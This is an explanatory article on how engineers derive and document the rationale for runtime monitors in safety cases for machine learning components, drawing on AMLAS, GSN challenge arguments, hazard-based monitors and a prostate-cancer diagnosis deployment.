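# Documenting the Rationale for Runtime Monitors in Assured Machine Learning Systems

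## What is a monitor rationale, and why does a safety case need one?

A monitor rationale is a written explanation of why the people responsible for a safety-related machine learning system monitor a particular variable while the system is in use. It identifies the part of the system's safety case that depends on that variable. For example, a self-driving car might monitor the light level around it because its developers trained and tested the pedestrian detector only in daylight, so their safety argument does not cover the dark. Engineers write the rationale before deployment for someone who may see an alert from the monitor long afterwards and may not have helped design the system.

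Documenting the rationale for a monitor is a safety engineering practice, and much of the work on it for machine learning comes from the University of York. The practice makes sense only to a reader who knows how engineers argue that a machine learning system is safe.

### The component and its safety case

An ML component is a trained model, with its pre- and post-processing, within a larger system. In a car, it might be the object detector that receives camera frames and returns a labelled box around each pedestrian and road sign. Developers usually build one by supervised learning, in which they collect inputs paired with correct answers and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs are close to those answers. Nobody writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. The data set takes the place of the detailed specification used for ordinary software, so how far anyone can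 trust the component depends heavily on what the data covered.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use in a defined environment. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that standards and regulations in nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases. They add that the argument holds only while its stated contexts hold, and this condition is the basis for monitoring.

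Engineers commonly draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard diagram notation with six main kinds of element. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) start from a component requirement that when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, its detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct position. They then translate this into requirements for the model. For example, it must detect any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and place features within 5 pixels of their true position, across the expected range of lighting and whatever the person's pose. A GSN fragment of the safety case might look like this.

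| GSN element | Role in the argument | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The detector identifies pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 metres |
| Strategy | The way a claim divides into smaller claims | Argue separately about performance (accuracy of at least 0.93) and robustness (lighting, pose) |
| Solution | Evidence | Results of tests on images that the developers did not use in training |
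| Context | The scope of a claim | The description of the roads and of the car's sensors |
| Assumption | A statement on which the argument relies without proving it | The car uses the detector only in daylight |
| Justification | The reason why a step is adequate | Why these tests are enough for this requirement |

Goals, strategies and solutions form a chain down the diagram from the top claim to the evidence, with contexts, assumptions and justifications attached at the side. If the car starts making trips after dark, one of those assumptions becomes false. The top claim is then no longer supported, even though the test report is still accurate about what it covers and the chain looks intact. Someone has to check the assumption against how the car is actually used, because rereading the evidence will not reveal the problem.

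The York method for building such a case is AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages. The first sets the scope of the safety case and identifies the safety requirements allocated to the component, and the second turns them into requirements on the model, such as the 0.93 above. Stages three to five cover the data, the training, and verification on data the developers have not used. Stage six covers deployment into the real system. At the end of each stage, the engineers fill in a template GSN argument, and the completed templates together form the component's safety case. AMLAS mainly addresses offline supervised learning, and Paterson and colleagues say they are concerned with traditional components such as image classifiers rather than large language models.

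Stage six introduces runtime monitoring. Developers must check throughout operation that the key assumptions about the system and its environment still hold, and must have a way to contain the risk if one fails. In the daylight example from Hawkins and colleagues, the car measures the light level and hands control back to the human driver when it drops below the level given in the description of the operating environment. The 2025 account of AMLAS adds a log of deployment assumptions, which covers hardware, sensors, software libraries and the inputs developers expect the model to receive. But it still lists as an open question how to develop monitoring that keeps the requirements and verification evidence valid throughout the system's life.

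### Why the argument can stop holding

A safety case written before deployment is partly a forecast. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, describe how it can fail: the system may behave in ways nobody predicted, its environment may change, or a component's performance may drift from what the developers expected. Some assumptions are wrong from the start. Those that become wrong after launch are harder to guard against because more care during development would not have caught them.

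Much of the concern about ML components is distribution shift, a change between the data used to build the model and the data it meets in use. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) gives four possible causes. The training data may never have represented the real domain, perhaps because people now use the system more widely than its designers intended. A subsystem that feeds the model, such as a camera, may be failing. An adversary may be manipulating the inputs. Finally, the underlying process may have changed, sometimes because people change their behaviour in reaction to the model, which the paper describes as especially pernicious. A monitor that only compares incoming data with training data could raise much the same alert in all four cases, even though the remedies have little in common, ranging from collecting new data to repairing a camera.

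Sometimes the list of hazards is itself incomplete. Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks the component against its safety requirements as it runs, from offline monitoring, which looks for wider changes that put the requirements in doubt. They illustrate offline monitoring with a decision-support system for prostate cancer diagnosis. After deployment, its users encountered a hazardous condition that the design-stage analysis had missed. The system's classification was correct but it had marked too little of the tissue, so an automatic count of misclassifications would not have included the case.

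### What a monitor can watch

Ashmore and colleagues sort the monitoring of a deployed model into four kinds.

- Inputs: a check, for example, that values lie within acceptable bounds before they reach the model.
- Environment: a comparison of the surroundings with what the developers assumed, as with the car's light sensor.
- Internals: protection against events such as a single event upset, in which an environmental effect changes the state of a microelectronic device.
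- Outputs: an old pattern in safety engineering, in which a highly dependable checker runs beside a less dependable part.

Which monitors deserve the most effort depends on the case. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, notes that input monitors are independent of the network they protect. This makes them simpler to engineer, but it also makes it hard to anticipate which inputs will cause that particular model to fail. They work well where the operational design domain (the stated conditions in which the system is meant to operate) has clear limits and the model is reliable inside them. Elsewhere, the survey favours techniques tailored to the specific model, such as monitoring its internal activations.

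Practitioners tend to monitor what is close to the model. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024), a survey of practitioners, found that about 63% reported monitoring inputs and outputs, about 62% outputs and decisions, 28% interpretability output, and 13% fairness. The question was about aspects of the models, so the results do not show how many teams also check their assumptions about the operating environment, on which much of a safety case depends.

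Some things that can undermine a safety case don't fit neatly into any of the four kinds. For example, if a carmaker replaces a camera or updates the vehicle's software, test results from the old platform may no longer apply. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy therefore count both physical sensors and procedural checks, such as a routine for recording changes to the vehicle, as runtime monitors. In this broad sense, a runtime monitor is any mechanism that checks during operation whether a stated condition still holds.

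Runtime monitors often check for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, cites SMIRK, an automotive system whose developers combined a GSN safety case with a monitor of this type. SMIRK's safety response can stop a potentially unreliable output from directly influencing what the vehicle does. However, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, observe that not all out-of-distribution data pose a safety risk, and that a good detector of such data is not necessarily a good safety monitor. Detecting an unfamiliar input therefore does not by itself establish whether any claim in the safety case has failed.

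### The monitoring strategy justification

*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) presents a process for deciding which parts of a safety case a change affects, partly to save work. Retraining produces a new model, and engineers may be unable to predict how even a small change in the data will affect it. Under current practice, they would have to repeat the whole of AMLAS each time. With transfer assurance, they would keep the parts of the safety case that the change doesn't affect and reassess the rest. They can do this only if they know which parts are unaffected.

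The process has three stages. During initial development, engineers review the evidence, assumptions, contexts and justifications in the safety case and identify the changes that would invalidate the argument. They use these to draw up a monitoring strategy, which defines the data to monitor, the nature of the sensors, and the analytical basis for a trigger (the condition on the monitored variable that requires a response). During change analysis, people assess what a trigger means for the safety case. During redevelopment, the team retrains the model where necessary and updates the safety case and the monitors to match.

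The first stage produces the monitors and a document that Picardi and colleagues call the "monitoring strategy justification". Whoever assesses a trigger must understand the safety case and why the monitor was created, and the justification helps them do so. Each monitor that the team modifies during redevelopment gets its own justification document for the next assessment. The justification and the analysis of the trigger also inform the decision about what to update.

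The paper is much less clear about what the document should contain. It gives no list of contents, template or example. The closest it comes is its definition of the strategy, which covers the data, the sensors and the basis for a trigger. The document would presumably have to justify each of these three choices by reference to the safety case, but that is an inference from its name and use. The monitor rationale applies the same idea to a single variable.

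The safety case already supplies some of this information, since the daylight assumption is in its diagram. But it may not record the link from the light sensor to that assumption. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy complain that current approaches often use whatever information happens to be available, or rely on engineering judgement alone to decide what to monitor. A variable chosen in that way can't be traced to a claim unless someone works out the connection and writes it down.

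The system can respond to some alerts without anyone consulting the rationale. When the light becomes too poor, the car hands over control at once, and the driver doesn't need to know which statement in a GSN diagram has just become false. According to Vardal and colleagues, the response to a monitor includes both action by the system, such as a switch to a fallback or to restricted operation, and consideration of the impact on the safety case. The rationale is for the people who consider that impact. They may want to know, for example, why handovers have become common on a route where the developers expected the car to drive in good light.

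Some variables can only be given a general rationale. Picardi and colleagues also suggest counting emergency stops, or the times a car hands over to its driver, as precursors of accidents. A rise in either indicates a problem but not which safety claim is affected, and they expect the development team to follow it up with a causal analysis. A rationale for such a monitor can justify tracking the variable, but it gives the assessor less to start from than a rationale that identifies one assumption.

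### An alert with and without its reason

An example in the same paper shows how much the reason for a monitor can matter, although Picardi and colleagues do not work through the arithmetic. An object classifier reached 0.87 accuracy in verification. The developers assume that the system will encounter a certain class of object once every 10 hours of operation, and they judge the component acceptable, reasoning that risk depends on both the impact of a misclassification and the likelihood of an encounter. A monitor counts the model's predictions of that class, and a shift in their frequency raises a trigger.

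Suppose that the 0.87 applies to this class in particular, which an overall accuracy figure does not guarantee, and count each encounter as one chance to err. The expected error rate is

(1 − 0.87) × 0.1 = 0.013 errors per hour,

or about one error in 77 hours. If encounters double, to one in every 5 hours, the rate becomes 0.13 × 0.2 = 0.026 per hour, or one error in about 38 hours. The model has not changed. Its accuracy is still 0.87, and a repeat of the verification tests should give much the same result as before. The risk has doubled all the same, provided that each error does as much harm as it did.

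An engineer who is told only that the class frequency is up may dismiss the alert, since meeting more objects of one kind is no malfunction and every accuracy figure looks normal. Or she may treat it as distribution shift and order the model retrained on the new mix of data, which costs money and puts the existing safety case in doubt without any assurance that the new model will make fewer of the errors that matter. An engineer who knows that the risk claim assumed one encounter in 10 hours will first check that claim to see whether 0.026 errors an hour is still tolerable. It may be, if the original claim had margin. If it isn't, and she decides to retrain, she knows the model needs an accuracy of 0.935 on this class to bring the rate back to 0.013 at the new frequency.

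The rationale also helps when the count falls, because the monitor counts predictions while the safety case depends on encounters. Leaving false alarms aside, 0.1 encounters an hour and a correct recognition rate of 0.87 give 0.087 predictions an hour. If that count halves, the objects may have become half as common, in which case the error rate has also halved and the risk claim is safer than before. Or the objects may be as common as ever and the model may now recognise only 43.5% of them, which would raise the error rate to about 0.057 an hour, more than four times the original figure. "Class frequency down" describes both cases, but someone who knows what the count is meant to represent will see the need to tell them apart.

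In another of the paper's examples, a speech recognition model was trained only on adult voices. The safety case records this as context, and a monitor looks for input that is not an adult voice. Taken alone, an alert from this monitor and one from the encounter counter both indicate a change in the inputs. If the encounter rate changes, the engineer can recalculate the risk using the new rate, but recalculating won't help when a child speaks to the system, because the evidence never covered children. The model may handle the child's voice well, but nobody has tested it.

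## How are the monitored variables derived from the safety case?

Engineers can get a first list of variables by picking out the assumptions and contexts in the safety case. The University of York's *Monitoring RAS operation*, a page of guidance on robotic and autonomous systems, gives two conditions for including one of these. It must hold for the system to count as safe, and it must be capable of becoming invalid during operation. The daylight assumption meets both. The safety of the pedestrian detector also depends on the developers having labelled their test images correctly, but this fails the second condition because nothing that happens on the road can change the labels. Someone has to find any labelling errors by checking the data, since there is nothing for a monitor to measure.

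This approach covers only what the safety case already presents as an assumption or a context. Claims and evidence can also fail in operation. For example, a test report may describe a software version that is no longer in use, and the diagram may contain no assumption about versions. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy therefore examine every element of the argument.

### Writing the case against the safety case

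The method comes from dialectic argument, which sets out the reasons against a conclusion alongside the reasons for it. In GSN, an engineer can use a dotted arrow to attach a challenge claim to any element of the diagram. A challenge claim would undermine the element if it were true, and counter-evidence supports it as a solution supports an ordinary goal. If the challenge is valid, the element is defeated.

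Hawkins and Ryan Conmy write these challenges before deployment and call the result an operational dialectic argument. Every challenge is still hypothetical when the system enters service, because the events that would provide counter-evidence have not happened yet.

1. Take one element of the GSN argument, such as a claim, a piece of evidence, a context or an assumption.
2. Ask which events that could foreseeably happen in operation would defeat it.
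3. Write each answer as a challenge claim, worded so that it becomes true if the event happens.
4. Name the counter-evidence that would show that it had become true.

They then decide, for each item of counter-evidence, what to monitor, by which criteria to judge it, and what will act as the trigger.

The daylight assumption shows why each step is worth writing out. The event is someone driving home after dark with the detector running. The challenge claim could be "The car has used the detector outside daylight", and the counter-evidence would be a low light reading taken while the detector was in use. An engineer who went straight from "daylight" to "light level" might forget to check that the detector was in use, and her monitor would then raise an alert for every car parked overnight.

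### Three chains from a self-driving car

The paper's worked example is part of a safety case for a self-driving car on public roads. Its top claim, G2.1, is that the implementation of the object detection component addresses safety requirement SR1. Two branches support this claim. The testing branch (G2.1.1) contains the claims that the component passed the relevant test cases, that these were sufficient for the car's operating context, and that the test platform was sufficiently representative of the real vehicle. The development branch (G2.1.2) covers the ML model, the design decisions, the rigour of the development process, and a design review that found no hazardous errors.

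The derivation of the variable for missed detections starts at the top claim, G2.1, which would be false if the cars on the road performed worse than SR1 requires, however good the test reports were. The challenge claim, CC1, is therefore that the observed performance in operation does not satisfy SR1. Measures of detection performance in operation would support CC1, so the engineers monitor the number of pedestrians that the detectors miss per 1000 miles across the fleet. Almost anything that makes the detector worse should eventually increase this number, so a rise doesn't identify the cause. The paper doesn't say how a fleet operator would learn about a pedestrian that the detector missed.

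The second chain concerns changes to the vehicle, such as a replacement camera. The claim at risk is G2.1.1.3, which concerns the test platform. The challenge claim, CC3, is that the vehicle platform has changed since deployment, and the counter-evidence is a vehicle change report. The monitor is a procedure for reporting modifications, so its effectiveness depends on how well people follow it.

The third chain concerns changes to the software. The argument about sound design and development covers only the software that the engineers designed, developed and reviewed, so it does not apply to a car running anything else. Challenge claim CC8 is that someone has changed the object detection component since deployment, so the engineers monitor its version number. Their monitor triggers only on an unapproved version, although an approved update also makes CC8 true as worded. This narrower trigger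 makes sense only if approving an update includes checking that the development argument covers the new version, and the rationale for this monitor should include this condition.

These three monitors would react at different times. If a new camera makes the detector worse, the change report can be available before the car has missed anyone. The missed-detection rate will show the problem only after the fleet has driven enough miles with the new camera, and some of the misses by then may have been dangerous. A variable derived from a low-level claim can therefore give an earlier warning than one derived from the top-level claim, but only for the specific failure the engineers anticipated.

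The paper lists nine items of counter-evidence in all.

| Item | Counter-evidence | Challenge claim it would support |
|---|---|---|
| OpEv1 | Measures of object detection performance in operation | Performance in operation does not satisfy SR1 |
| OpEv2 | Observations of the context of operation | The operating context deviates from the one predicted in development |
| OpEv3 | Vehicle change reports | The vehicle platform has changed since deployment |
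| OpEv4 | Software bug reports | Problems with the object detection software have come to light |
| OpEv5 | Incident reports from vehicle operators | Not given |
| OpEv6 | Camera maintenance records | Not given |
| OpEv7 | Measurements of camera drift | Not given |
| OpEv8 | Object detection software update | The object detection component has changed since deployment |
| OpEv9 | Lidar error status | Not given |

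The four items without a challenge claim come from parts of the wider safety case that the paper doesn't print. Some of these can be guessed. For example, the trigger for camera drift is a rate of drift above the design assumption, so the safety case must contain such an assumption. The reason for monitoring the lidar is harder to guess. The safety case may rely on it to find pedestrians that the camera misses, or the detector may need both sensors to work at all, and these two possibilities would call for different responses to a lidar fault. Someone who inherited this list without the diagrams would have to guess at the reasons for monitoring, which a monitor rationale is supposed to prevent, even though the engineers had derived every variable properly.

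The published diagram contains no challenge to the claim that the component passed its tests. That seems right, because operation cannot change a past result, only whether it still matters, and the challenges to the neighbouring claims about the test cases and the test platform cover that.

### What each version of AMLAS puts on the list

The car example includes the claim that the ML model satisfies its safety requirements, but the paper omits the further argument that supports this claim. AMLAS covers that argument, and in its deployment stage developers must keep a log that helps them decide what to monitor. The contents of this log changed between the two published versions of AMLAS.

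In the 2021 version, Hawkins and colleagues require an erroneous behaviour log. Developers use what they learned from testing and verification to predict how the model's outputs may be wrong, and they record these predictions. They also record erroneous inputs, which may come from noise in other components, a complicated environment or an adversary. In one example, a pedestrian passes behind another object and briefly disappears from the detector's output. Since people don't vanish, the system can ignore a gap of a few frames after it has identified someone. Logging the gap makes it a candidate for monitoring, and an engineer might want to know how long such gaps last.

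The safety argument then uses the log in three claims. G6.6 is the claim that the system's design is robust to the erroneous behaviour in the log. Beneath it are the claims that the system monitors that behaviour well enough to identify anything that could violate a safety requirement (G6.8) and that the system's response is acceptable (G6.9). Developers must separately explain, in justification J6.2, why their list of erroneous behaviour is sufficient. The 2021 version also requires developers to monitor key assumptions, including the one about daylight, and to consider them in the argument for G6.6, but it doesn't provide a separate log for these assumptions.

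In the 2025 version, Paterson and colleagues replace this log with the deployment assumptions log. One such assumption concerns the software library. In their example, developers build a detector with one library and deploy it with a lighter one, which stores the model's weights at lower precision and may reduce its performance. The candidates for monitoring are now the conditions the model needs. The argument has a single claim about them, G6.4, that a through-life assurance process will ensure that people manage any violation of the assumptions acceptably.

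The newer log is the better starting point for writing a monitor rationale. "We assume this library" gives part of the reason for monitoring the library version, and the rest is the claim that would fail if that assumption were false. The old log could easily omit a library update, since an update is not itself an erroneous behaviour, although it may cause one.

However, a team that follows only the 2025 log could fail to record the component's weakness with pedestrians behind parked vans, even after seeing it repeatedly in testing. Such a scene violates no assumption about the deployment, because the developers expected both vans and pedestrians. The newer text calls for online monitoring of the component's performance against its safety requirements, which should detect the resulting errors, but the argument template has no claim specifically about this monitoring. The template also drops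 the old distinction between noticing a problem and responding to it, as well as the justification for why the list is complete. A team can keep both logs, and for a perception system it probably should.

Both versions use the code DD for their log, but G6.6 refers to a different claim in each. In the 2021 version it is the claim about robustness to erroneous behaviour, while in the 2025 version it is the claim that the component passes its integration tests. A monitor record that cites "AMLAS G6.6" without a year could therefore lead readers to the wrong part of the argument.

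### Starting from hazards or from available data

Engineers can also derive monitors without going through a safety case. SMOF, a framework from the French research laboratory LAAS-CNRS, starts from the ways a robot might hurt someone. *Case Study Report*, from the same project, describes how engineers list hazards through a risk analysis and extract from each one a safety invariant, a condition that must remain true to keep the system safe. They then model the invariants and combine them with the interventions available to the monitor, such as applying a brake, to produce safety rules.

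Suppose the hazard is that a mobile robot hits a person at speed. The invariant might be that the robot moves at less than 0.5 metres per second whenever someone is within 2 metres. The monitored variables are then speed and distance, and the intervention is to brake. *SMOF* (Machin, Guiochet and colleagues, 2018) builds its rules around a safety margin, so the robot would begin to brake a little before it reached the limit. A robot that never moved would also satisfy the invariant, so the framework checks that the rules leave the robot able to do its job. *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, from LAAS-CNRS, reports that the laboratory has applied SMOF to a manufacturing robot, an airport maintenance robot and a robot that feeds livestock.

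A monitor of this kind has a short, clear rationale because it follows directly from the hazard. It also works whatever the cause of the danger, even one the engineers didn't foresee. The robot should brake near a person whether it is moving too fast because of a faulty model, a bad map or a worn motor. But such monitors cannot show that the evidence for a system's safety is out of date. A car with unapproved software might drive for months without breaking any invariant about speed or distance, even though nobody would have good grounds for calling it safe.

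The two approaches overlap more than this contrast suggests. AMLAS derives its safety requirements from hazard analysis, so a pedestrian that the detector misses should appear on both lists. The lists differ mainly because hazard analysis adds physical states in which the system must act at once, while the safety case adds facts about versions, test platforms and operating conditions on which the evidence depends.

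Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) combine elements of both in a set of argument templates for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. In their design, a monitor checks an ML sensor with three guards, one for the environment, one for the internal health of the model and one for its behaviour. Engineers first define an operational envelope, a safe and useful region of operation that they can describe in terms easier to assure than the model itself. The monitored variables are those that indicate the system is leaving this envelope. Defining the envelope may be impossible for complex behaviour. Even where it is possible, a tiny change in the input can sometimes cause a large, mistaken change in the model's output, and the guards may not detect it if both outputs lie within the envelope.

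Their templates also include a table of "defeaters", reasons why the argument for the monitor might fail, which they collected at workshops with outside experts. One is that the monitor may go out of date as sensors degrade or the environment changes. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy say that the safety case must justify the effectiveness of the monitors. Each monitor is therefore part of the argument and open to challenge. For example, if the car's light sensor ages and starts to read too bright, the car will keep driving after dusk without raising an alert. The sensor therefore needs an entry on the list too, perhaps a regular calibration check. Neither work offers a rule for when to stop adding such entries.

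Hawkins and Ryan Conmy present no survey showing how common it is to monitor whatever data is available. Their own method is closer to that practice in the data it uses than it may seem. Nearly half of their list consists of bug reports, incident reports, maintenance records and software versions, which a manufacturer would probably keep anyway. The analysis gives the reason to examine these records as safety information.

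Monitoring whatever data is available can still reveal problems that nobody predicted. A team that plots every signal its cars record may see an odd pattern that corresponds to no challenge claim. It will also see many harmless patterns, and somebody would have to work out from scratch whether each one affects any part of the safety case. Broad data collection is therefore a reasonable supplement for a team that has the resources to investigate them, but a poor basis for deciding which alerts people must answer.

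### Is the resulting set of monitors sufficient?

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy claim that their method provides a way to justify that the monitoring requirements are sufficient, because it explicitly links them to the safety claims. These links do let a reviewer look for elements of the argument with no challenge attached and ask why, which she couldn't do with a bare list of variables.

But such a review only establishes that the engineers considered each element. For the monitors to be sufficient, the argument would also have to include everything that safety depends on, and the engineers would have to think of every event that could defeat it. The method covers only events that could "foreseeably" occur, so it omits any that nobody foresaw. It still depends on engineering judgement, but improves on judgement alone by directing engineers to one element at a time and leaving a record of the result.

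Paterson and colleagues go further and say that developers can use the deployment assumptions log as evidence that the monitoring requirements are "complete and correct". Comparing the monitors with the log can show that every recorded assumption has a monitor, but not that the developers recorded every assumption. They are most likely to have left out assumptions they didn't realise they were making.

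The prostate cancer system is the best test of these claims because it has had two hazard analyses, one by its developer and one in hospitals. Paterson and colleagues present its under-annotated tissue map as a hazard that the design-stage analysis missed. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller and somewhat different history.

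The system is the Paige Prostate Suite, which helps pathologists examine biopsies. It classifies a digital image of a slide as benign or as suspicious for cancer. If the slide is classified as suspicious, the software also produces a tissue map, an overlay that obscures the areas the software classifies as harmless. In the hazard that Jia and colleagues call H4, the software correctly classifies the slide as suspicious but marks only part of the tumour. This could happen, for example, when the tissue sample is fragmented.

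A team with clinical, machine learning and safety backgrounds found H4 by analysing how hospitals would use the software, without waiting for an alert from a monitor. They mapped the clinical workflow and applied a method called SHARD, in which analysts ask what would happen if each flow of information were missing, unintended, early, late or incorrect. This produced eight hazards, five of them from the word "incorrect". When the team compared H4 with the developer's analysis, they labelled it a "more refined" definition of a hazard, which suggests that the developer had already considered something like it in broader terms. That makes it a weaker finding than a hazard nobody had identified. The team also judged its probability low and its severity minor, partly because a pathologist makes the final decision.

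Even on this more modest account, the example counts against any claim of sufficiency. If the safety case's only claim is that the software classifies slides correctly, an engineer who asks what could defeat it will think of missed cancers and flagged healthy tissue, and will arrange to count both. Those counts would record an under-annotated map as a success. She has no reason to think about the map, because the claim doesn't mention it. Yet the software calculates the tumour's length and percentage from the map, and doctors give some weight to the tumour's extent when they consider whether a patient is suitable for surveillance. Once somebody has stated the hazard, the safety case can include a claim about the map, and the engineer can derive a variable from that claim, such as how often pathologists find cancer outside the marked area.

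In the study, one hospital required that the software have no direct access to patients' identities. Its systems therefore had to remove the identities before sending the slides and match the results to patients afterwards, which created a new way for results to be assigned to the wrong patient. The team added a unique link for each patient as a safeguard. The three hospitals in the project had different technical arrangements, so an assumption worth monitoring in one may not exist in another, even though the model is the same.

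Later clinical results don't establish how often H4 occurs. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (2026), whose lead author is Clare Verrill, covers 1613 cases from three specialist centres, of which pathologists reported 1049 with AI assistance. When pathologists consulted the software after forming their own opinion, the initial diagnosis or cancer grade changed for 21 of 386 patients (5.4%), and for 5 of them the change could have affected treatment. These figures describe pathologists' decisions, so an incomplete map would affect them only if it led a pathologist to decide differently.

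Repeating the hazard analysis at each new site would make a claim of sufficiency more credible, as the prostate study shows. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy already expect regular reviews in case the safety case needs more monitors. Their list also includes incident reports, which let operators describe problems that nobody wrote a challenge for. As of 2023, they had not yet evaluated the method, but planned to do so through case studies by independent engineers and by observing how well the monitors work in operation.

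Studies with independent engineers could even give a rough estimate of how many challenges were missed. Suppose two teams analyse the same safety case separately, and one finds 20 challenges and the other 15, with 12 in common, making 23 between them. The first team found 12 of the second team's 15, or 80%, so if the teams worked independently, its 20 challenges should be about 80% of all the challenges that exist. That would make 25 in all, including 2 that neither team found. The true total is probably higher, because engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same things. The estimate would also leave out any hazard like H4 for which the safety case contains no claim that either team could challenge.

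## What should the record for each monitored variable contain?

An engineer who has to respond to an alert needs more than the name of a variable and its limit. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) examined the metrics that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, ties to claims in a safety case. They observe that the standard and related literature give many examples of these metrics but often don't state how each one contributes to safety. The monitor record is the natural place to explain that contribution.

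### Three lists of fields

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy use a table to list the monitor, criteria and trigger for each item of counter-evidence. For the camera maintenance records, the monitor is the camera's calibration, the criterion is the time since the last calibration, and the trigger is a gap of more than six months. To find which claim the counter-evidence challenges, a reader has to look it up in the GSN diagram.

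Picardi and colleagues choose the data, sensors and trigger according to how a change in operation would undermine the safety case. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act through physical hardware, lists five items for each monitored condition, including a response with a deadline and an authority responsible for confirming or resolving the event.

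| What the field covers | Hawkins and Ryan Conmy | Picardi and colleagues | *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the safety case | Counter-evidence, which the diagram connects to a claim | How a change would undermine the safety case | Assumption or constraint |
| What to observe | Monitor | Data | Signal |
| How to observe or judge it | Criteria | Nature of the sensors | Update rate |
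| When to act | Trigger | Trigger and its analytical basis | Threshold or decision rule |
| What to do | No field | No field | Response and deadline |
| Who decides | No field | No field | Responsible authority |

Only the survey has fields for the response and the person in charge. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy discuss both elsewhere in their paper, but a team that copied their table into a spreadsheet would have no column for either. Only Picardi and colleagues ask for the basis of the trigger. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy explain in their text why they chose 10% for missed pedestrians, but not why they chose the six-month limit on calibration. An engineer whose camera was last calibrated more than six months ago can't tell whether the limit came from tests of the camera or from a convenient service interval.

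None of the lists has a field for why the engineers chose the variable, how the measurement could mislead, or which version of the model the record describes.

The process industry has a fuller format for its alarms. Slides on alarm management from the oil company BP include fields for an alarm's purpose, its possible causes, the consequence if an operator misses it, the recommended response and the priority. For example, one alarm sounds when something blocks the light beam of a gas detector. Its purpose is to show that the detector isn't working, and the consequence of missing it is a higher risk that gas will build up undetected. The format also has separate fields for the operator's response time and the minimum time to the event. Recording both is useful because an operator who needs ten minutes to respond can't prevent a harm that could happen in five, however well the alarm detects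 the fault.

The record for an ML component's monitor needs some fields that a gas detector's doesn't. The meaning of a blocked beam will hardly change in ten years, but an ML monitor depends on a claim about a particular model, supported by tests on particular data, and the team may since have replaced any of these.

### A record that combines the lists

A combined record could have thirteen fields. In the table, "new" marks a field that appears in none of the three lists.

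| Field | Question it answers when a trigger fires | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent claim | Which part of the safety case is in doubt? | All three lists, in different forms |
| Consequence of failure | Who could come to harm if the claim is false, and how? | New; Picardi and colleagues cover the effect on the safety case |
| Measurement | What did the monitor count, from which data and how often? | All three lists |
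| Reason for the choice | Why this variable, and which others did the team reject? | New |
| Gap between proxy and target | Could the number change while safety stays the same, or the reverse? | New |
| Trigger | Which condition has the variable met? | All three lists |
| Origin of the threshold | Why this number, and how much margin remains? | Picardi and colleagues |
| Meaning of a trigger | Is the claim false, or only in doubt? | New |
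| Known monitor failures | Could the fault be in the monitor? | New |
| Planned response | What has to happen, and by when? | *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* |
| Owner | Who decides, and who can change the trigger? | *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, for the first question |
| Model and data versions | Does the record describe the system that raised the alert? | New |
| Review date and history | Is the record still current? | New |

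Without the identifier of the dependent claim, the assessor has to search the whole safety case for the part that an alert concerns. An identifier can mislead if someone renumbers the diagram, as happened to G6.6 between the two versions of AMLAS, so the field should also include the claim's wording and the issue number of the safety case. The entry for the consequence of failure matters most when several alerts are open at once. Without it, a rise in missed pedestrians may wait in the same queue as an overdue calibration on a parking camera.

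If the record defines the measurement vaguely, two analysts can get different rates from the same logs. When the detector misses a pedestrian in 30 successive frames, one analyst may count one miss and the other 30. If the record omits the reason for choosing the variable, someone trying to cut data costs may substitute a cheaper one that looks equivalent. And if it doesn't describe how the proxy differs from its target, the assessor will probably treat them as the same, as she might with predictions and encounters in the object classifier example.

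The record should state the trigger in plain words, even though software implements it. Otherwise, nobody can check that the software follows the rule the engineers agreed on. The record should also explain where the threshold came from. Without that explanation, a team may respond to repeated false alarms by raising a limit from 10% to 20% without knowing whether the safety argument still holds at the higher limit.

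Engineers also need to agree on what crossing a threshold means. Ratiu and colleagues explain that under UL 4600, an indicator that crosses its threshold shows that the linked claim is false, although the claim can also be false while the indicator stays within its threshold. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy chose their 10% trigger so that the detector would still meet its safety requirement when the alert arrived, but they also describe triggers in the same paper as thresholds beyond which the safety case can be considered no longer valid. Either convention can work, but an assessor who assumes the wrong one may withdraw a car that still meets its requirement, or leave one on the road that doesn't.

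Monitors can also fail. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists incomplete coverage, stale information, incorrect thresholds, service interruption and alert overload, and it asks developers to specify how each monitor behaves when it fails. This request is separate from the survey's five items, so a team using only that list could miss it. Without this information, an assessor may spend a week examining the detector when the fault is in the software that uploads the logs, or may take a lack of alerts from a failed monitor as a good sign. Ratiu and colleagues propose checks on the indicators themselves, which they call meta-SPIs. One looks for system-level losses that occurred without any lower-level indicator in the safety case crossing its threshold. For example, if a car hits a pedestrian and the missed-detection rate had not changed, somebody should re-examine the monitor for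 that rate.

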